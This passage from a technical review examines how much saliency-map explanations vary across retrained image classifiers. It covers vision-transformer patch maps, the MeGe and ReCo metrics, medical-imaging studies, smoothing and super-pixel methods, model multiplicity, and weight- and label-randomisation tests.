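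Apicella and colleagues used a milder version with images. They compared two networks' maps only when both predicted the same class for that image. They included only networks whose accuracy was within a set limit of the best, and they varied that limit from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. On images, the overlap between maps hardly changed as they relaxed the limit, so small differences in accuracy explain little of the disagreement. For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least one pair of networks with similar accuracy predicted different classes, so it matters on that dataset whether a study holds the explained class fixed.

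### Vision transformers whose maps turn inside out

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) found vision transformers whose maps have no useful average across seeds, unlike the maps discussed so far, which varied around a common average. Depending on the seed, the map marks either the object or everything else.

The maps come from patch decoding, which does not use gradients. A vision transformer keeps one list of numbers for each patch of the image and another, called the class token, for the whole image. The final layer normally computes class scores from the class token alone. Patch decoding applies that layer to each patch's list instead, and the resulting scores form a map.

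Schaffer and colleagues measure the share of images in which the object's patches score higher on average than the background's. They call a network aligned if this share is at least two thirds, inverted if it is below one third, and unexplainable otherwise. The networks they tested differ in much more than their seed. Most of the published classifiers were aligned, but a few with high accuracy were inverted, as were all the CLIP-style networks, which match images with captions.

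To isolate the effect of the seed, they trained small transformers on artificial images with an 8 by 8 object placed at random in a 20 by 20 field of noise. Some networks had to classify the object and others had to match the image with a paired list of numbers. They used three seeds for each setting. The contrast between object and background had the strongest influence on the type of map but did not fully determine it. In one of the matching settings, the three seeds gave one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable network, all with similar performance. Three seeds are too few to estimate how often this happens.

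A theorem for a one-layer transformer shows that the training objective may not favor one type of patch map over another. Schaffer and colleagues describe weights that compute the best possible classifier for a simple task and contain one adjustable factor, $\alpha$, inside the attention step. The network's class scores are the same for every permitted $\alpha$, but the patch map changes. It is aligned on average if $\alpha$ is positive, inverted on average if $\alpha$ is −1 or less, and almost flat if the magnitude of $\alpha$ is very large.

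This goes further than the result of Black and colleagues, whose two classifiers give the same labels but different scores. It also can't happen with plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, which depend only on the scores. Patch decoding reads an internal layer, where equivalent networks may store the same information in opposite ways. Grad-CAM also reads an internal layer, but Schaffer and colleagues did not test gradient-based methods.

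Averaging would hide the disagreement if half the networks produced a certain map and the other half produced its exact negative. The mean map would be blank, even though each network's map was clear. The SNR would be zero, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{n}$ would still give zero, so training more networks would only make the blank result more certain. The matrix of pairwise similarities would show the two groups, with values of 1 within each group and −1 between them.

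## Variation across training data and architectures

In practice, both training data and architecture vary between networks. A hospital retrains its classifier when new scans arrive, and two laboratories that study the same disease rarely use the same dataset or architecture. Such networks normally differ in their random seeds too, so only the variation in their saliency explanations beyond what a new seed alone produces can be attributed to the data or architecture. Few studies measure this excess variation.

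### Networks that did and did not see the image

A training procedure is algorithmically stable if removing one example from the training set hardly changes the network's predictions. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) wanted saliency maps to be stable in the same way. If the map for a photograph of a panda changes a lot when that photograph is removed from the training set, the network probably relied on something peculiar to the photograph rather than on features that pandas share.

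Fel and colleagues split the dataset at random into five folds and trained five networks, each on four of the folds, because retraining a network once for every image would take far too long. Each image was therefore left out of one network's training data. They compared that network's saliency map for the image with each of the other four networks' maps, which gave four distances per image. The distance is one minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation between the two maps.

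Each distance goes into one of two sets. $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ holds the distances between networks that both classified the image correctly, and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ those where exactly one of the two was right. Cases where both were wrong drop out. The first score, mean generalizability (MeGe), turns $\bar\delta$, the average distance in $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, into a similarity:

$$\text{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \bar\delta}$$

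MeGe is 1 if the maps are always identical and falls as they move apart. The second score, relative consistency (ReCo), measures how well some threshold $\gamma$ separates the two sets. Let $a$ distances from $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ and $b$ from $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ be no larger than $\gamma$, and let $c$ from $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ and $d$ from $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ exceed it. Then

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma} \left( \frac{a}{a+b} + \frac{d}{c+d} - 1 \right)$$

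ReCo uses the share of small distances between saliency maps that come from two correct networks, and the share of large distances that come from one correct and one mistaken network. It is high when the maps are close for networks whose predictions agree and far apart for networks whose predictions differ. This is the same idea as COSE, applied to pairs of networks.

Suppose $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ contains 0.5 and 0.8. The average of the first set is 0.3, so MeGe is $1/1.3 = 0.77$. For ReCo, try each threshold in turn:

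| Threshold | First fraction | Second fraction | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1 | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 2/2 | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 4/5 | 1/1 | 0.80 |

ReCo is therefore 0.80, at a threshold with only one distance above it. A weakness of the printed formula is that a single distance can decide the score. Among 10,000 distances, 9,000 of them from $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, ReCo would be at least 0.90 if the largest distance came from $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. Fel and colleagues call the two fractions the true positive rate and the true negative rate, but the denominators of those rates would be the sizes of $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. With these usual denominators, the example scores 0.75, at a threshold of 0.3, and no single distance can decide the result. Some published ReCo scores are as low as 0.02, which the printed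 formula would rarely produce from thousands of distances, so the software probably used the usual rates.

### MeGe and ReCo by method and network

Fel and colleagues tested seven saliency methods. The table combines their CIFAR-10 results with the ImageNet scores from Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), which gives a fuller account. The ImageNet networks sorted images into 50 classes.

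| Method | MeGe, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ReCo, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ReCo, CIFAR-10, 1-Lipschitz | ReCo, ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
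| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

On the two ordinary ResNets, the methods with coarse or blurred maps (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and RISE) have the highest ReCo. Low resolution alone could explain a high MeGe, but it is a weaker explanation for a high ReCo, because blur makes maps more alike whether or not both networks predict correctly.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input score higher than the plain gradient on MeGe, but not on ReCo for CIFAR-10. Fel considers their MeGe scores artificially high, because both methods multiply the map by the image, which is the same for every network. This multiplication can't raise ReCo in the same way, because it increases the similarity between maps just as much when one network is mistaken as when neither is.

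Some of the MeGe values are also inconsistent with the stated distance. That distance, one minus an absolute correlation, never exceeds 1, so MeGe cannot fall below 0.5. Yet the plain gradient scores 0.45 on CIFAR-10, and Grad-CAM scores 0.34 on ImageNet. The scores must use a different distance or scaling, so readers cannot convert them back into correlations. If that distance depends on the overall brightness of a map, the ranking of methods is also doubtful.

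To check that the scores respond to what a network has learned, Fel and colleagues added noise to 5, 10 or 30 percent of the layers in some networks and trained others with the same percentages of labels wrong. MeGe and ReCo both fell as these percentages increased, but a measure of faithfulness did not. That measure blacks out random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in the class score with the total saliency the map gave to those pixels. It makes sense that faithfulness didn't fall, since a map can accurately describe a bad network. MeGe and ReCo depend on both the network and the saliency method, so a low score doesn't show which of the two is at fault.

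The fold procedure also cannot show how much the data matter. Any two of the five networks share three quarters of their training images, so their data differ only modestly. Fel and colleagues treat the training procedure as deterministic, but unless every run uses the same seed, the distances include the effect of the seed. Separating the effects of data and seed would require a second group of networks trained on identical data with different seeds, as in Victor's coral experiment. Testing whether it matters that one network never saw the image would require comparing these distances with those between two networks that both saw it. The five networks already provide such pairs, but MeGe leaves them out.

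The largest improvement in the table comes from 1-Lipschitz networks. When the image changes by some amount, the output of such a network changes by no more than that amount. On CIFAR-10 these networks reached about the same accuracy as ResNet-18, 78 percent, and raised both ReCo and MeGe for every method except Grad-CAM++. SmoothGrad's ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90. The metrics and the pixel-level methods stayed the same, so this time the networks themselves must be responsible.

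It is less clear that the slope limit caused the greater consistency. The 1-Lipschitz networks had only three convolutional layers and used average pooling, while ResNet-18 is much deeper. Shallowness and average pooling were both associated with better agreement across seeds in Woerl and colleagues' small networks, so a shallow network without the slope limit might have gained much of the same consistency.

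### Repeatability and reproducibility on chest X-rays

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compares saliency maps within and across architectures. Arun, Gaw and colleagues trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet121 for each of two diseases, using 10,675 chest X-rays for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and 14,863 for pneumonia. They defined repeatability as the SSIM between the maps of the two InceptionV3 networks, and reproducibility as the SSIM between the maps of an InceptionV3 network and the DenseNet121. The networks for each disease performed similarly. The probability of ranking a patient with the disease above a healthy one was 0.89 to 0.91 for pneumothorax and 0.93 to 0.94 for pneumonia.

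Eight saliency methods were judged against two baselines. The lower baseline was an SSIM of 0.5, the midpoint between no similarity and identity. The higher baseline came from networks trained on radiologists' markings to mark the diseased area directly. The outputs of two U-Nets for pneumothorax had an SSIM of 0.976, and those of two RetinaNets for pneumonia had an SSIM of 0.802.

For pneumothorax, only two methods scored above 0.5 on repeatability, and none did on reproducibility. For pneumonia, four did on repeatability and three on reproducibility. XRAI, which divides the image into regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients, scored highest of the eight methods in all four comparisons. Its repeatability for pneumonia, 0.836, was the only score above the high baseline.

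Neither baseline is good. The U-Nets and RetinaNets learned to reproduce the same markings, so their outputs should agree. Mostly blank outputs also get a high SSIM from their empty areas. An SSIM of 0.5 has no particular meaning. Arun and colleagues measured two better reference points for another test, and the table lists them beside the scores.

| Maps compared | XRAI, pneumothorax | XRAI, pneumonia | SmoothGrad, pneumothorax | SmoothGrad, pneumonia |
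|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same X-ray, two InceptionV3 networks | 0.643 | 0.836 | 0.176 | 0.270 |
| Same X-ray, InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 | 0.487 | 0.754 | above 0.176 | 0.184 |
| Different X-rays, same network | 0.631 | 0.646 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Same X-ray, InceptionV3 before and after randomising its weights | 0.814 | 0.723 | 0.565 | 0.253 |

XRAI's best repeatability for pneumothorax is 0.643, barely above the 0.631 for maps of different patients. Correcting for that baseline leaves 0.03 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The same correction gives 0.54 for pneumonia, so the agreement there is real. The correction is a little severe because the maps of different patients come from one network. By contrast, the plain gradient's maps of different pneumothorax X-rays have an SSIM of only 0.239, so it could show a lot of real agreement and still fall below the 0.5 threshold.

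The last row shows a more surprising result. For pneumothorax, a trained network's XRAI map looked more like the map of the same network with random weights than like the map of a second trained network. XRAI takes the outlines of its regions from the image, so they are the same for every network. Arun and colleagues suggest that merging small regions into larger ones stabilises the maps. It probably does, but it stabilises the randomised network's map as well.

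Changing the architecture lowered agreement for all eight methods on pneumonia and for five on pneumothorax. On pneumothorax, the maps from SmoothGrad and from its combination with Integrated Gradients agreed better across architectures than within one. Each comparison used only one pair of networks, and the published standard deviations measure variation across images, so a different second InceptionV3 might have reversed some of these differences.

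Pretraining also contributed to the drop, along with architecture. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new final layer. The two InceptionV3 networks therefore shared nearly all their starting weights, whereas an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121 could not. Repeatability between networks trained from scratch would have been a fairer comparison for reproducibility, and it would probably have been lower.

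The ranking of methods also depends on the similarity measure. In a shorter paper on the pneumonia data, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across architectures when measured by Spearman correlation, while XRAI's were the most similar when measured by SSIM.

### Glaucoma networks and a warning about high correlations

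Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (*In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, 2023) varied both training data and architecture in one study. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it in photographs of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The researchers trained four architectures (VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and Xception) on five folds each, producing 20 networks.

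Sigut and colleagues compared saliency maps by region rather than pixel by pixel. They used the six sectors into which ophthalmologists divide the optic disc and added the background as a seventh region. For each map, they kept the pixels that scored at least 75 percent of the maximum and calculated the share that fell in each region. With 148 test photographs, each network has 1,036 shares per method. The researchers measured the agreement between two networks by the Spearman correlation of their shares.

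As a baseline, they randomised each network's weights and correlated the result with the original. These correlations stayed between about −0.25 and 0.25. They also retrained the networks with half of the labels randomised, and dropped Guided Backpropagation and Score-CAM, two of the nine saliency methods, because their maps stayed too similar.

When the training folds changed, the median correlations for VGG19 and InceptionV3 were generally between 0 and 0.25, about what a randomised network can reach. ResNet50 and Xception had higher medians, some above 0.5. When the architecture changed and the fold stayed the same, the average correlation was around 0.125, and every pair of architectures except ResNet50 and Xception had some negative correlations. Sigut and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the fold. But the folds overlap heavily, and networks of the same architecture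 again shared their pretrained starting weights.

These correlations are low for such a coarse measure, but the threshold comes before the averaging. Only a handful of pixels in a speckled gradient map may reach 75 percent of the maximum, so the sector shares can depend on very few pixels, and averaging cancels little of the noise. Some disagreement also comes from the labels, because each map explains the class that its own network predicted. Pooling all the photographs, however, makes the correlations too high, because a sector that scores high in most photographs raises them even if the maps of individual eyes don't match.

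Sigut and colleagues warn against Arun and colleagues' practice of treating a high correlation between different networks' maps as a merit of the saliency method. If two areas of the retina carry the same information about glaucoma, one network may learn to use the first and another the second, and both will diagnose equally well. An accurate method should then give different maps for the two networks. A method that gave the same map for both would produce a higher correlation but be wrong about at least one of them.

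This argument is right about what the score can't prove, but it doesn't show that redundancy caused the low correlations for glaucoma. One could test this by covering the area marked on one network's map and checking whether that network's prediction changes more than the prediction of a network whose map marks a different area. If both predictions change equally, the difference between the maps is weak evidence that the networks use different parts of the image.

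### Architecture and saliency method together

In Re Depaolini and Hasson's authenticity networks, DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3 had less consistent Grad-CAM maps than the other architectures. However, the ten versions of each were about as similar in their predictions and internal representations as the versions of the other architectures. So a difference in map agreement between two architectures may come from how the saliency method works on each architecture rather than from one of them training more consistently.

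*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that the stability of saliency maps depends on the combination of model and explanation method. The study covers three architectures trained to sort chest X-rays into five classes. It compares maps from the first stage of training, when most of the pretrained layers are frozen, with maps from the second, when some of those layers are unfrozen. It includes only X-rays that all three architectures classify correctly in both stages, so changes in the predicted label don't affect the comparison. The paper advises developers to look for an architecture whose maps are stable under several methods before deployment, rather than average conflicting methods afterwards. However, its measure follows a single network through training, so an architecture that is stable in this sense could still give different maps if retrained.

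Explanations seem to vary more when models differ more in design. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared models with the same predictions on 24 datasets. Explanations of which features mattered agreed strongly between models of the same type, but much less between models of different types, such as a decision-tree model and a linear model, even when they had trained on the same data. The gap may be smaller between image architectures, because two convolutional networks can represent nearly the same functions, while a tree and a linear model can't.

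### Gaussian smoothing

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) studies whether SmoothGrad can reduce the variation in saliency maps caused by differences in training data and architecture, without training many networks and averaging their maps.

They define the stability error as the largest expected change in a map when one training example is replaced. For the plain gradient, they prove an upper bound that shrinks as the training set grows and rises with the number of training steps. For SmoothGrad, the bound has an extra factor that falls towards zero as the noise level $\sigma$ increases. In the introduction, they describe the improvement as proportional to $1/\sigma$, but the theorem gives a power of $1/\sigma$ between 0 and 1, so doubling the noise reduces the bound by less than half. For ordinary training, the proof also requires smooth activation functions, which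 excludes ReLU.

Smoothing can lower the stability error without making the maps look more alike, because Ye and Farnia measure the plain distance between two maps and smoothing shrinks the maps. If a class score never exceeds $B$ in absolute value, its average gradient under noise of level $\sigma$ can't be longer than about $0.8B/\sigma$. With enough noise, every map approaches zero, and so does the distance between any two. For example, the maps (2, 0) and (0, 2) are 2.8 apart. Halving them to (1, 0) and (0, 1) reduces the distance to 1.4, but they still highlight entirely different pixels.

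Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks on non-overlapping sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs each. They compared the maps using two measures better suited to studying variation across networks, SSIM and the IoU of the 500 highest-scoring pixels. Scaling down a map's values does not change the IoU. They also compared published networks with different training settings or architectures. For the smoothed maps, they averaged the maps for 100 copies of each image, with added noise of 15 percent of the pixel range.

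| Networks compared | Map | SSIM, original | SSIM, smoothed | Top-500 IoU, original | Top-500 IoU, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, separate training images | Plain gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Two ResNet50s, separate training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Two ResNet50s, separate training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
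| Two ResNet50s, different training settings | Plain gradient | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | Plain gradient | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Plain gradient | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing doubled the IoU between plain gradient maps from two networks trained on separate images. The networks shared roughly 60 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and 110 after, while random selections from a 224 by 224 image would share about five. The agreement is therefore well above chance in both cases, but most of the top pixels still differ. Shrinking alone doesn't explain the larger overlap, though part of it may come from smoothed maps having larger bright patches. Comparing smoothed maps of unrelated photographs would show how large that part is.

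Grad-CAM has by far the highest SSIM, at 0.87, but its two maps rarely peak in the same place. For a 224 by 224 photograph, ResNet50's last convolutional layer is a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell covers 1,024 pixels. The top 500 pixels therefore fit within the area of one cell, and an IoU of 0.11 means that the strongest evidence is usually in different places on the two maps.

The table also gives a rough comparison of data and architecture. Replacing all the training images left plain gradients with an SSIM of 0.163. Going from ResNet34 to ResNet50 gave 0.141, hardly lower, and going from ResNet50 to a transformer gave 0.095. Without a pair of networks that differ only in their seed, it is impossible to say how much of the disagreement in the first case comes from the images. The transformer Swin-T and the convolutional ConvNeXt-T had a higher SSIM than two ResNet50s with different training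 settings, so knowing whether a network is a transformer doesn't tell us how well its maps will match another's. (The advantage that Daroya and colleagues found for transformers under COSE concerned changes in each network's own predictions.)

Smoothing changes what the map describes, from the slope at the photograph to the average slope over noisy versions of it. Two networks can be more alike in their average slopes than in their slopes at the photograph, even though smoothing doesn't change the networks themselves. Ye and Farnia describe the drawback as a loss of fidelity, by which they mean the distance between the smoothed map and the original one. They prove that this distance grows at most in proportion to $\sigma$, and in their experiments it rose steadily with the noise. Fidelity in this sense is narrower than faithfulness, because a smoothed map could still accurately describe what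 the output depends on, which only a test on the output can show. Ye and Farnia recommend little smoothing for finding the cause of one network's mistake and more for learning about the phenomenon behind the data.

### Super-pixels

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, averaged over space. A super-pixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, such as a patch of fur or sky, and standard software finds these groups without using the network. If pixel $i$ belongs to the group $G$, its new score is the average gradient in that group:

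$$S_i(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{j \in G} \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_j}$$

Gong and colleagues prove that averaging a saliency map within groups of pixels never moves it further from the ideal map that unlimited data and perfect training would produce, provided that the ideal map is averaged in the same way. The proof holds for any grouping, even a random one, because averaging removes all differences within a group and adds none. For example, the maps (3, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0) have a correlation of 0.33 and disagree about the most important pixel. Averaging the first two pixels turns both maps into (2, 2, 0, 0) and raises the correlation to 1, although the networks still disagree as much as before.

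Gong and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, and two published EfficientNet-B0 networks for ImageNet. Super-pixels clearly raised the SSIM between the maps on both datasets, and they raised MeGe on CIFAR-10. Part of the increase in SSIM must come from using the same super-pixels for both maps, which makes them flat inside the same regions and makes them jump at the same edges. This would raise the SSIM even between maps of pure noise, and XRAI's resemblance to the maps of a randomised network suggests that the increase can be large. Gong and colleagues think that low resolution may explain why Grad-CAM is so stable.

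To check whether the coarser map still reflects what the network uses, they tested it on 200 ImageNet photographs against square patches and random groups, keeping the number of groups the same. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels, so a lower remaining class probability is better. The insertion test adds those pixels to a blank image, so a higher probability is better. The last column uses the same kind of correlation between saliency and output as Fel and colleagues. All values are percentages for the plain gradient.

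| Grouping | Deletion | Insertion | Correlation with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | 14.0 | 54.2 | 27.9 |
| Super-pixels | 13.8 | 62.9 | 27.2 |
| Square patches | 21.4 | 58.0 | 26.8 |
| Random groups | 23.0 | 42.9 | 24.1 |

Super-pixels scored only slightly worse than single pixels on two tests and better on insertion, while random groups scored worse than single pixels on all three. This is better evidence for the method than the rise in SSIM. The proof applies equally to any grouping, but only groups that follow the picture's content kept the map informative. Results were weaker for Integrated Gradients, whose deletion score worsened from 11.3 to 13.4. The gain on insertion may also be partly due to the test itself, since a network can probably recognise a whole patch of fur more easily than scattered pixels.

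Dividing each photograph into 1,000 to 2,000 super-pixels worked best, which is about 25 to 50 pixels each for a 224 by 224 image. Larger super-pixels reduced both the SSIM and the correlation with the output. A map made this way can support a claim about a dog's ear but is too coarse to support one about a few hairs within it.

Coarser summaries of saliency maps can be stable even when individual maps are not. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into regions and correlates the regional scores of networks trained in different ways. For ResNet50 and InceptionV3, most of these correlations were highly stable across seeds. This supports claims about which regions matter across a dataset, but it doesn't show how much the map of any one image would change.

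Developers can also put smoothing inside the network, where it can change what the network learns during training. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) combines adversarial training with a layer that smooths the internal feature maps. Adversarial training alone made the saliency maps sparser and more stable under small changes to the image, but it could also make them less stable under changes that left the prediction the same. Adding the smoothing layer improved stability and kept most of the sparsity, and people rated the explanations more highly. All these tests change the image and keep the network fixed. Testing whether such networks also agree with one another would require training several and comparing their maps at the original resolution.

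## What the spread does and does not show about reliability

How much saliency maps of the same photograph vary across retrained networks does not by itself show whether the maps are reliable. People tend to trust maps that agree and doubt maps that differ, but whether either judgment is right depends on what the map is supposed to explain and on where the agreement comes from.

### From different maps to unreliable maps

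The argument against relying on a single map has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If saliency maps revealed which parts of an image predict its label in the data, equally accurate networks trained on those data would give similar maps of that image.
2. Such networks often give very different maps. For ResNet18's plain gradient, for example, Woerl and colleagues measured more noise than signal.
3. One network's map is therefore weak evidence about which parts of the image predict the label.

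The doubtful premise is the one about equally accurate networks. Suppose that two pixels have the same brightness in every image of a dataset, so $x_1 = x_2$, and that this brightness determines the label. Three networks might learn the scores

$$f_A = x_1, \qquad f_B = x_2, \qquad f_C = 2x_1 - x_2$$

These scores are identical on every image in the dataset, but the gradient maps are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1). All three maps are correct. Darkening only the second pixel leaves $f_A$ unchanged, lowers $f_B$ and raises $f_C$. Even a perfect saliency method would give these networks different maps, so the premise is false, and the differences are not evidence that the method is inaccurate. Sigut and colleagues gave the same reply about their glaucoma networks.

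The reply does not change the conclusion, however. Someone who saw only the map for $f_A$ would think that the second pixel has nothing to do with the label, although it predicts the label perfectly. Someone who saw only the one for $f_C$ would think that a bright second pixel is evidence against the label. If a network is accurate on new images, a faithful map can support the claim that the marked region carries useful information, but it can't show that the unmarked regions carry none or which region matters most in the data.

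The argument fails for a claim about one network. If a hospital wants to know what $f_A$ depends on, the answer is the first pixel, and $f_B$ is irrelevant. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) calls this use of explanations model auditing and contrasts it with scientific inquiry.

Networks that use the same features can also get different maps, because the saliency method is noisy or depends on an internal layer. The spread is then a fault of the method. Measuring the spread more precisely won't distinguish this case from the three networks above, but changing the pixels and checking how the outputs respond can.

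Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, ask whether a saliency method should produce identical maps for networks that behave identically. They think the answer depends on whether the researcher cares about the networks' intermediate layers. But they define identical behaviour as identical outputs across a dataset. $f_A$ and $f_B$ meet that definition, yet their correct maps differ, even for a researcher who doesn't care about intermediate layers. Requiring identical maps makes sense only if the networks' outputs match on every possible input, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' stricter version of the requirement.

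### Many equally good models

Researchers call this situation model multiplicity or model indeterminacy. In *The Curious Case of Arbitrariness in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Taik and Farnadi (2025) describe multiplicity as the study of arbitrariness across a set of "good models", meaning those a developer would be likely to deploy. Black and colleagues' theorem shows how far the gradients of such models could differ in principle.

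Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured the effect on explanations for three tabular datasets about credit and insurance. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models, covering 408 combinations of model type and settings with three random seeds each, and kept the best 3 percent. They also trained the best combination 100 times, changing only the seed. They explained the predictions for 1,000 applicants with Shapley values, and used the same random samples for every model so that sampling couldn't cause disagreement.

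The table gives the probability, in percent, that two models disagree about an applicant's five most important features.

| Disagreement | Models compared | UCI Credit Card | Give Me Some Credit | Safe Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different top five | Seeds only | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.9 |
| Different top five | Best 3 percent | 90.3 | 69.8 | 89.2 |
| A top-five feature changes sign | Seeds only | 9.3 | 10.4 | 0.6 |
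| A top-five feature changes sign | Best 3 percent | 54.9 | 29.0 | 23.6 |

Requiring the same top five features is a strict standard, since one swap between the fifth and sixth breaks it. A change of sign is more serious, because the feature counts against the applicant in one model and in the applicant's favour in another. Sign changes were fairly rare when models differed only in their seed, and common among models of different types and settings.

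Agreement on a prediction did not reliably indicate agreement on its explanation. On two of the datasets, the rank correlation between prediction uncertainty and explanation agreement stayed between −0.17 and 0.23. Give Me Some Credit was the only dataset where explanations clearly agreed less when predictions were less certain, with correlations from −0.34 to −0.58. Predictions can agree when explanations don't because an explanation depends on the shape of the model's function around a point, rather than on the value at that point, which determines the prediction.

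For linear models, Brunet and colleagues worked out when a feature's score can change sign. Suppose that the features are independent, that any model within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest loss counts as equally good, and that $\alpha$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The weight of feature $k$ can then lie anywhere in an interval of width

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_n x_{k,n}^2 + \alpha}}$$

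With a mean square of 1, no penalty and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the interval extends 0.1 to either side of the best weight, so any weight smaller than 0.1 can change sign. Correlation between features widens the interval, to 0.32 on either side for two such features with a correlation of 0.95. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, so image networks probably have a lot of this freedom, although the proof covers only linear models.

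Brunet and colleagues concede that explanations may vary because they are accurate, since an accurate explanation should change when the model's function changes. They worry about how applicants use the explanations. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her existing lines of credit counted against her, when a trivially different model would have counted them in her favour. The explanation is right about that decision, but she may use it to prepare her next application, and the bank may have retrained its model by then. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also warns that periodic retraining can make the inconsistency worse, and finds that ensembles give more consistent explanations than single models do.

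Marx and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of a single explanation. They collect all models whose loss on the training data is close enough to the minimum, and take the lowest and highest score that any of them gives a feature. If the set of candidate models is simple enough and contains the true one, this range includes the true model's score with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Deep networks are so flexible that the range could be too wide to be useful. The researchers therefore used a different version of the method, which makes assumptions in advance about which models are likely, to compute a range for each pixel of a handwritten 2. The ranges narrowed as the number of training digits rose from 10 to 1,000, so more data made the explanation less uncertain. Retraining on the same data reveals some of this uncertainty but does not reduce it.

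### From agreement to reliability

The opposite argument starts from maps that agree:

1. Errors that arise by chance, in training or in the saliency method, differ from network to network.
2. The maps of several networks agree.
3. The maps are therefore mostly free of errors.

The spread across networks does not reveal errors that all the networks share. Marx and colleagues generated data with three features, of which the first two were highly correlated and only the first affected the outcome. They fitted a linear model to each of 100 random subsamples of one dataset. The models consistently underestimated the importance of the first feature, probably because the subsamples shared chance patterns in that dataset. Anyone who judged the explanations by their agreement would have been confident in a value that was too low.

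Saliency maps can also agree because they share an image, an architecture or a method. A method that always marked the centre of the image would produce perfect agreement, although ReCo would expose this by including networks that predict different classes. Cohesion is even weaker evidence of reliability when it means the compactness of one map, since blur alone can make a map compact.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one is one way to check whether agreement is related to learning.

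### Random weights and random labels

Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests of this kind. The weight test randomises the trained weights, sometimes in only one layer. The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it fits more than 95 percent of them. This network can only memorise the shuffled labels, so its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing. In both tests, a map that depends on what the network has learned should change.

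| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit still counts as positive evidence |

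Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map pixel by pixel, also failed the weight test. Some of these maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector.

Edges can appear in a saliency map without any learning. For example, suppose a network with one convolutional layer slides a random 3 by 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In an area of even brightness, they are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the gradient changes. The edge is therefore visible in the map for almost any filter, and maps from two otherwise unrelated networks can show it in the same place. Morcos and Leavitt add that edges also attract human attention,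 so such maps look sensible to people whether or not they are informative about the network.

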